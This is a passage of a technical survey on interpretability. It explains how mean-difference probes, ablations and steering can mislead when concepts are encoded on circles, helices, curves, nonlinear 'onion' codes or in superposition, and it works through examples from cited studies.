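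In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute this to a later component that was already opposing the deleted one. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Deleting the first component removes both the 5 and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. The later component seems to have repaired the damage when it has only stopped subtracting. This explanation is simpler than a backup that switches on after damage, and a model never experiences such damage in training.

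They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation of these neurons gradually. At λ = 1 it had its normal value, at λ = −1 it had the value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and λ = 0 was halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switched on after damage would contribute a constant amount up to some threshold and then jump. They found that the contributions were close to a straight line:

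contribution = a + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. For 52 of these it was negative, so the component contributed more as the original signal got weaker. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two intermediate values well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. These results support constant opposition rather than a backup that switches on, at least for these components. The study covered only one task and only components whose output weights favoured words for true or false, so the count of 52 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common such opposition is elsewhere.

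The λ scale also shows how much an ablation's effect depends on the replacement value. If the class averages are 8 and 10, setting an activation of 10 to zero gives λ = −9, far outside the range where the straight line holds. Setting it to the midpoint, 9, gives λ = 0. Two studies could therefore ablate the same component and find different amounts of self-repair just because they used different replacement values.

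These experiments disabled layers, heads and neurons, not mean-difference directions, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a later component opposes the removed part of the activation. The model's final performance then shows the net effect of the ablation, which can be much smaller than the feature's direct contribution.

### Interventions that work through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to find an effect along a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in 2024. As Jiang summarises their result, an intervention on a subspace can change the output as if it had changed the feature, while working through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

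An activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. The direction (1, 1)/√2 mixes the two numbers, and the activation's component along it predicts the concept perfectly. An interchange intervention replaces a base activation's component along this direction with that of a source activation. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the intervention adds (1, 1) to the base and produces (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes. The direction therefore passes the interchange test, although the model never uses the concept at this site.

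Ablation can give the same false result. Removing the mixed direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the dormant number also changes, from 0 to −0.5. If this harms the output, the investigator may conclude that the model depends on the concept.

The mean difference in this example is (2, 0), so its dormant component is zero, and interchange or ablation along it correctly has no effect. In general, the true mean difference includes a dormant component only if that component's average differs between the classes, though an estimate from too few examples can include one by chance. Methods that choose a direction for its effect on the output, such as distributed alignment search, are more prone to the problem because a dormant pathway can produce the effect used to choose the direction.

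Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real models, and Ahmad and colleagues note that others have contested the claim about dormant pathways. An investigator can check for warning signs by testing whether the intervention moves parts of the activation outside their usual range on ordinary inputs, and whether the effect remains when those parts are held at their normal values.

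## Concepts that take several dimensions

Most of the concepts in the experiments so far have two values, so a single direction can capture the whole difference between the classes. A concept with many values, such as the day of the week or the position of a robot's hand, can spread over several dimensions. A mean-difference direction then captures only part of the concept, and for some concepts it captures nothing because the differences cancel.

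A concept that takes several dimensions can still be encoded linearly. If an activation stores a position as three coordinates in a three-dimensional subspace, a linear map can read all three, but a single direction gives only one number, its dot product with the activation. Researchers disagree about whether to call circular representations linear. Lee and colleagues class circles and spirals as nonlinear. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, regard the circles they found as linear in one sense, because the circles lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear in another, because that subspace is not a line.

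For steering, it matters more whether the concept's values lie flat in their subspace or along a curve. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a flat example from MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. A linear readout of the gripper's position needed three dimensions, gained nothing from more, and explained 92% of the variance in houses left out of the fit. Moving the gripper by a given amount also shifted the activation in roughly the same way from any starting point, so a mean difference should give a usable vector for "ten centimetres to the left". The days of the week lie on a circle, so no single vector can shift the activation forward one day from every starting day.

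### Working through the weekday circle

Put Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees around a circle of radius 1. The last column of the table shows which day is nearest after adding the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78):

| Day | Position | Nearest day after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | Wednesday |
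| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | Wednesday |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | Thursday |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | Thursday |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | Friday |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | Monday |

A mean-difference probe can easily detect a single day. The six days other than Monday average (−0.17, 0), so the mean difference for Monday is (1.17, 0). After scaling this direction to length 1, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the rest score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, and the same construction works for every other day.

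Moving forward by one day is another matter. The seven displacements, from Monday to Tuesday and so on round to Monday again, form a closed loop and sum to zero. Their average is therefore exactly zero, although each has a length of 0.87. The "before" and "after" groups contain the same seven points, so even a nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. "One day later" describes a change between two states, and on this circle the change is a rotation:

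(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

The shift in each coordinate depends on where the activation started, which a fixed vector cannot reproduce.

Leaving out a pair makes the result worse. Suppose an investigator includes the six steps from Monday to Sunday but forgets the step from Sunday back to Monday. The average is then one sixth of the vector from Monday to Sunday. Scaling up this supposed "one day later" direction and adding it to Monday gives Sunday, one day earlier. The warning sign is that the individual displacements point in very different directions, with an average cosine of −1/6 between pairs of the seven.

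Ablation can mislead here too. Removing the Monday direction leaves only the second coordinate, where Monday is at 0 and the other days also average 0, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess at detecting Monday. But Monday still has a distinct value, between Thursday at 0.43 and Friday at −0.43, and a later layer that responds only to values near zero could detect it. Removing all linear information about the seven days requires removing only two directions, because the seven means lie in one plane.

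### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

A two-dimensional cloud of activations might be just two separate one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
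- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, one of which takes fewer dimensions. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. The weekday circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, however the axes are rotated. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues used two scores: the minimum mutual information between the parts across all rotations, and the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a line.

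Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for candidate multidimensional features. A sparse autoencoder uses only a few directions at a time, so to describe a circle it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle's plane, with neighbouring directions similar to each other. Grouping the learned directions by cosine similarity can therefore recover the plane. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century this way. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on the product of the two scores, and several groups that no one could interpret scored as well or better. Engels and colleagues don't know whether those groups are real features that people fail to recognise.

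To test whether models use the weekday and month circles, Engels and colleagues posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day or month token to a point on a circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's weekday circle, the answer depended on the point's angle.

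Averaging out the rest of the activation removes any other representation of the day at that token. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating patterns, such as their last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models represent a number a as a matrix times the list

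[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry is a straight line, and each period T adds a circle. The numbers 7, 17 and 27, for example, share a position on the circle for T = 10. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the full list generalises this to four circles.

They fitted this formula to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and tested it by patching. They ran a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the formula's value for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer:

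| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole activation. For multiplication and division, it does worse than the same number of principal components, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

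The circles alone achieve about 95% of the helix's effect on addition, but a mean-difference probe can miss them. Suppose an investigator looks for a "plus one" direction by averaging the change from a to a + 1 over all a from 0 to 99. The sum telescopes to the difference between the representations of 100 and 0. All four periods divide 100, so under the formula every circle returns to its starting point and cancels, leaving only the line. The investigator would get a clean direction that increases steadily with the number.

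Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by turning the circles like the hands of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that into an answer. Combining two angles requires products, as in

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

They could not isolate this multiplication in the model. The helix for a + b also explained less of the computation in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B.

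### A count that a linear probe reads almost perfectly

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model represents it along a curve. The clearest example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, but it has to track how many characters the current line contains. After layer 1, a linear regression predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

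Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean activation for each count from 1 to 150, a natural extension of the mean difference to a concept with many values. The 150 means traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A regression can still succeed on such a curve because it needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily, regardless of the curve's shape in the other directions. Someone who looked only at the regression would probably conclude that the count lies along one direction.

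The model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it substantially harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the mean for the true count with the mean for a different count within the subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that a curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable with activations of similar length. A straight line would require some very long activations, and a transformer's normalisation steps discard much of the difference in length. The second is that an attention head can rotate one curve onto another, so that the count and the line width align just before the line of text is full. The highest cosine between a count vector and a width vector was about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 inside the head. If the count and width were each a single number,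 the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line of text.

The geometry becomes much simpler late in the model, where the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary therefore separates words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary derived from the average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. A mean-difference probe for "the next word won't fit" could therefore work well in these layers, even though a single direction poorly describes the counts behind that decision.

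A model can also represent a single quantity along two separate directions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that MolmoBot has one direction for distances to the target below 15 centimetres and another for distances from 15 to 70 centimetres, with a cosine of only 0.04 between them. Erasing 32 directions for the longer range reduced the long-range R² from 0.84 to near zero but left the short-range R² at 0.71. In a control with artificial activations that stored distance along one direction, the same procedure gave a cosine of 0.95, so splitting the range did not cause the low cosine. An investigator who ablated the long-range code and tested the robot only as it grasped an object could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use distance.

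### Steering along a curve

If the values of a concept lie on a curve, one can steer along the curve instead of a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two methods in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along the straight line that mean-difference steering follows.

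Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the values in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The idealised circle shows why, since the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and across the four tasks the curve was 2.8 times better on average.

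Both paths have the same endpoints, so adding the full mean difference may still turn Tuesday into Friday, but adding half of it does not give a day halfway between. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same problem with numerical predictions. Steering along a mean difference from predictions centred on 300 towards ones centred on 700 did pass through 500, but the spread there was much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

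Several methods make the push depend on the starting point. In work on image generation, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) learns a function e that finds an activation's position along a concept and a function γ that turns a position back into an activation. To steer by α, it adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line with direction w, this reduces to αw, which is ordinary steering.

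*PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between personas, proposes dividing the distance along the curve by the straight-line distance to judge whether following the curve is worth the extra work. On the idealised weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days, where the two methods are almost equivalent, and 1.38 for days three apart.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) apply a polynomial transformation to the activations, take the mean difference there and map the result back, which produces a curved path in the original space. In artificial data, the advantage over linear steering grew with the curvature. Their method also beat a linear one on behaviours such as power-seeking in two small language models. Their evidence that the models' activations are curved is harder to interpret. They estimated distances with an ensemble of networks, using a method that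 lengthens any path through regions where the networks disagree, so the apparent curvature could partly reflect sparse data.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the points between the seven averages mean something, which fitting a curve through the averages doesn't show. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. The ring might therefore represent time continuously.

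Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The shifts around the ring were real but at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

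They also steered the model as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far along the mean difference between late and early phrases, with its component along the ring removed, changed the prediction by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 in the other. Time of day thus has its own direction, which a mean difference can find, and the small shifts around the ring appear not to affect it.

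When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activation stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre, as if distance from the centre reflected confidence, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. In web text, activations for the same day looked scattered. When Gupta and colleagues swapped in all seven days after the same preceding text and subtracted the average of the seven activations, most of the scatter disappeared and seven clusters remained. The preceding text had mainly shifted all the days together, and matched pairs remove this kind of variation from a mean difference.

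Gupta and colleagues also argue from sensitivity, which is how much a small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and steering around the ring at layer 2 changed the output in steps. For movement along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves. Averaged over all directions, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama and about 1 in GPT-2 XL. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the activations a model normally produces. The evidence from time of day and web text is stronger.

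These results are compatible with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, because that team steered at layer 28 of 32, where an activation maps fairly directly onto output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues also found smooth changes there. Weekdays take only seven values, so the finding may not extend to quantities with many closely spaced values, such as character counts. Even if the ring is really seven separate states, those states still lie in a plane, and the "one day later" vector still averages to zero.

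### A circle that the model doesn't compute with

The rotation by 51.4 degrees describes how the days are arranged, but a model need not perform that rotation, and Llama-3.1-8B appears not to. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when the model is asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February.

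They showed this by using distributed alignment search to find the subspaces that control the answers at the last token, then copying activations in those subspaces between tasks. When they copied that part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. Copying in the other direction made addition problems produce the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers although both correspond to September, so at this layer the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

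The month circle was present at the input month's token in every layer. At the last token, where the addition takes place, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, similar to those in the number helix. Just 28 neurons in that layer's MLP do most of the addition. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. Each of these 28 neurons multiplies two readings of the activation, and in the calendar and clock tasks about 17 of them take one reading from each input. This multiplication could supply the products that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, but only in models like Llama, because GPT-J's MLPs do not multiply readings this way.

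Engels and colleagues took their interventions as evidence that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, but their results are equally compatible with a rotation and with base-10 addition. Changing the circle at the input token changes which day or month the later layers receive, however those layers then use it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, which Engels and colleagues did not use, and they caution that other models may work differently.

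The mismatch between the concept and the computation also affects a mean-difference probe. Suppose a researcher builds one for the answer "February" at layer 18, averaging over questions whose sums are 2, 14 and 26 in equal numbers. Averaging shrinks the signal on the period-10 circle to 54% of its length and the signal on the period-5 circle to 21%. The signal for even numbers keeps its full length because all three sums are even, but it is the same for April, June and every other even-numbered month.

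## Concepts that no linear probe can read

A single direction misses much of a concept encoded as a circle or a helix, but a linear map can still recover the concept from the subspace that contains it. Other concepts can be encoded so that no linear function of the activation recovers them, although a simple nonlinear function does so perfectly. Such codes are easy to construct, and small trained networks have learned at least one. There is much less evidence that pretrained language models rely on them.

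### Two concepts with equal class means

Suppose an activation has two numbers that record two features of a film review. The first, a, is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second, b, is 1 for a formal review and −1 for an informal one. The exclusive-or of the two features is true when exactly one of them holds:

| Review | Activation (a, b) | Exclusive-or | Product ab |
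|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, formal | (1, 1) | False | 1 |
| Favourable, informal | (1, −1) | True | −1 |
| Unfavourable, formal | (−1, 1) | True | −1 |
| Unfavourable, informal | (−1, −1) | False | 1 |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so their mean difference is zero and no linear probe can beat a constant guess in expected loss. But the sign of the product ab always identifies the class. Disc colour in the Othello network had this structure because it is the exclusive-or of whether a disc is "mine" and whose turn it is.

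Every linear score also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves each class unchanged but reverses the order of every pair of scores, so a random positive example scores above a random negative one exactly as often as below it.

Accuracy can be misleading, though. The rule "true unless a + b is greater than 1" is correct for three of the four kinds of review, so a linear threshold can reach 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its loss is lowest when it gives every review a probability of one half.

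A network can compute the exclusive-or of features a and b with two ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b), the other computes ReLU(b − a), and their sum is 2 when the features differ and 0 when they match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the same pair of neurons in a hand-built network that checks whether two inputs are equal. An ordinary MLP step could therefore use information that a linear probe on its input cannot detect.

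The mean difference gives no direction for steering. Adding (2, −2) makes the exclusive-or true for all four reviews, but only by making every review favourable and informal.

A concept can also depend on an activation's distance from the origin. Suppose one number, h, records a reviewer's verdict, with 3 and −3 for strong opinions and 1 and −1 for mild ones. If favourable and unfavourable verdicts are equally common, strong and mild reviews both average zero, and every linear score again has an AUROC of 0.5. The rule |h| > 2 separates them perfectly. Multiplying h by 3 turns either mild opinion into a strong one with the same sign, but adding a fixed number cannot do this for both. For example, adding 2 turns 1 into 3 but turns −1 into 1.

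Real data are rarely so balanced. If 60% of the strong reviews are favourable and the mild ones remain evenly split, the mean difference and its AUROC are both 0.6. The direction still represents the verdict, and another rule can read the strength perfectly, but an investigator might conclude that the model weakly represents strength of opinion along this direction.

### Onion representations

Trained networks can also learn codes that depend on magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to copy sequences. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector, using learned gates to control how much each token changes each number in the vector. The network read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them in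 order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. Its state therefore had to hold the entire sequence when it finished reading.

Networks with 48 to 1,024 numbers in the state all solved the task, with at least 95% of sequences exactly right. Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. They used a form of distributed alignment search to learn a rotation of the state and assign its dimensions to positions. They then swapped the dimensions for some positions between two sequences and checked whether the network produced the correct mixture. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the share of sequences that came out exactly right:

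| Size of state | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Magnitude-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The linear interventions worked in large networks and failed almost completely in the two smallest. The difference may come from how the gates closed. In a large network, groups of gates closed sharply at different times, which froze different parts of the state for different tokens. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new token entered the same dimensions at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

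A toy version needs only two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). Let each token have 0.4 times the scale of the previous one, so the first three have scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence A B B becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

The first number is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.56), so the second token is B. Subtracting 0.4 × (0, 1) leaves (0, 0.16), so the third is also B. The same steps decode a sequence of any length, up to the limits of numerical precision, because with a ratio below 0.5 all the later tokens together contribute less than the current one.

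The two numbers always have the same sum for sequences of a given length, so every linear score depends only on their difference. Across all possible sequences, such a score detects whether the first token is A with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for the nth token is 0.5 + 0.5ⁿ, so it falls to 0.75 for the second token, 0.625 for the third and 0.502 for the ninth. The class means still differ for later tokens, but the difference soon becomes too small to help because earlier tokens cause much more variation along the same line.

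The magnitude-aware intervention changes a token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled according to the token's position. Csordás and colleagues learned the token vectors and scales by optimisation. When they held constant the parameters that make the scale shrink with position, accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

In the toy version, this intervention is the same as mean-difference steering. Over all sequences, the average state with A in third place minus the average with B in third place is (0.16, −0.16). Adding this vector to the state for A B B gives (1.16, 0.4), which is exactly the state for A B A. The vector's length is critical, because adding twice as much gives (1.32, 0.24), which the network would decode as A A B. So a direction can be nearly useless for detection but still steer perfectly at the right strength. It is an open question whether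 plain mean differences would work as well as the learned vectors in the trained GRUs.

At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and an ordinary nonlinear probe, an MLP, recovered only 4%, while a probe designed to extract one token at a time recovered 97%. (These must be scores for whole sequences, since guessing a single token would be right about 3% of the time.) Someone who tried only the two standard probes could have wrongly concluded that the state did not contain the sequence.

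The network seems to have learned this code because of how it reads the state. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which made peeling much harder. In these GRUs, also of size 64, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and the intervention on pair subspaces reached 95%. A separate direction for each combination of token and position would require 270 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30. However, using fewer directions helps only if the network can remove each token after producing it.

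These results come from small models on an artificial task. An onion code suits a sequence that the model reads back in a fixed order, but it doesn't give direct access to, say, the fifth item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, because language models also pack many features into limited space, but they did not test this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to read each position of short number sequences from several kinds of recurrent network. The probes were nearly perfect for simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some sequence positions for GRUs and LSTMs. Onion codes in the GRUs and LSTMs could explain this, but so could other codes.

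### Linear sums that linear probes cannot read

The toy onion is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position. By the definition that Garg and colleagues use, this makes it a linear representation, even though no linear function can read the later tokens reliably. They separate two properties that researchers often treat as one:

- Linear representation: the activation is a sum of feature vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its vector.
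- Linear accessibility: for each feature there is a probe bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) says that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". This is true when the feature vectors are linearly independent, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be independent.

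Suppose three features have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and at most one is active at a time, with a value of 1. The possible activations are those three points and (0, 0), so the activation always determines which feature, if any, is active. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any linear probe's score at (1, 1) is the average of its scores at the other two points, and at least one of them must score as high as (1, 1). No linear threshold can therefore pick out the third feature, although the rule "both numbers are positive" can.

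In larger spaces, the problem comes from many small overlaps. A probe's reading is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other features

If k features are active, as many as k overlaps can add together. To keep the total error below ε in every case, each overlap has to be about ε/k or smaller. The largest overlap among m random unit vectors in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d), so random vectors need about k² log m / ε² dimensions.

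Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better, even when the probes differ from the feature vectors. The table of overlaps between m probes and m feature vectors has rank at most d, but a table with ones on its diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. Counting these pairs shows that at least one probe overlaps substantially with 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates those k features makes that probe's error too large.

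For a fixed error, the number of dimensions needed grows as follows:

| Decoder | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | At most about k log(m/k) |
| Linear | At least about (k²/log k) log(m/k), and at most about k² log m |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use these formulas to estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. They set the unknown constants to one, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. In their simulations with up to 200 features, nonlinear recovery started to work at about twice the formula's value, which would raise 920 to about 1,840.

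These bounds cover the worst possible combination of active features, and typical combinations are much easier to read. Suppose a million features have random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and the 100 active ones all have a value of 1. If the features are independent, the mean difference for a feature is close to that feature's vector. A probe using this vector outputs 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus interference from the other active features. Each of those contributes an overlap with a standard deviation of 1/64, so the total interference from 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean of either class, so the probe is wrong about 0.07% of the time.

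So superposition alone would rarely make a probe for one common concept return a null result on varied text. It causes more trouble when probes are used to read every feature at once. With a million probes, an error rate of 0.07% produces about 700 false alarms alongside the 100 features that are active. Superposition also matters when features tend to occur together, because their interference does not average out.

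The same limit applies to single neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features, and that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't help. A ReLU neuron in the next layer has this form, so it can detect a feature on its own only if the feature is linearly accessible to it. Several neurons together could decode more, as in the exclusive-or example, but Garg and colleagues leave the limits of such decoders open.

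### Probes on new combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when familiar features appear in unfamiliar combinations. They generated artificial activations by adding together random feature vectors. There were more features than dimensions, but only a few were active at once. The task was to predict whether the value of feature 1 exceeded 0.5. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from one half of the full set in the training data and from the other half in the test data.

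With up to 500 features, linear probes had an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations, where guessing would give about 0.5. Sparse coding reached 0.92. It learns feature vectors from unlabelled data, then searches for the smallest set of them that adds up to each activation. When it was given the true feature vectors instead, accuracy rose to about 0.97 and stayed there with up to 10,000 features. With learned vectors, it did worse than the linear probe once there were thousands of features. The nonlinear information was therefore available at every size, but sparse coding had trouble learning the vectors when there were many features.

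The gap between 0.83 and 0.97 has two possible causes. The linear probe may be unable to read the feature even with ideal training data, or it may have learned to rely on the features that always accompanied feature 1. Training a probe on every combination of features would help separate these explanations. The second is confounding, which more varied training examples might fix without a nonlinear method.

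Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem, since probes on their outputs were no better than probes on the raw activations. In the conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed most of this failure to the encoder, which estimates the active features in a single step. In a later version, they found that replacing the encoder did not close the gap, and attributed the failure mainly to inaccurate feature vectors.

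Sparse coding's advantage over linear probes nearly vanished in real language models. On eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.4% and 92.2%. These tests did not measure performance on new combinations of features, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

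### Why exclusive-ors are often readable in language models

Linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features from a language model, which they could not do if the model stored the two features only as separate directions. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in models, even for pairs with no obvious joint use, such as whether a statement begins with a particular name and whether it contains the word "not".

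A small interaction between the features is enough to produce such a direction. With a and b equal to 1 or −1, suppose the activation is

h = av + bw + c(ab)u

where v, w and u are at right angles, u has length 1, and c is small. The last term means that the model writes feature a slightly differently depending on b. On balanced examples, v and w cancel in the mean difference for the exclusive-or, which leaves −2cu. A mean-difference probe can then read it well if there is little noise along u.

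Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for these interactions. They may be side effects of other computations. For example, two features may share attention heads or neurons, so that the presence of one alters how strongly the model writes the other. Or the model may store a useful combination, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan". If a, b and their conjunction are each 0 or 1, then

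exclusive-or = a + b − 2(a and b)

so a linear probe that can read all three can also read the exclusive-or.

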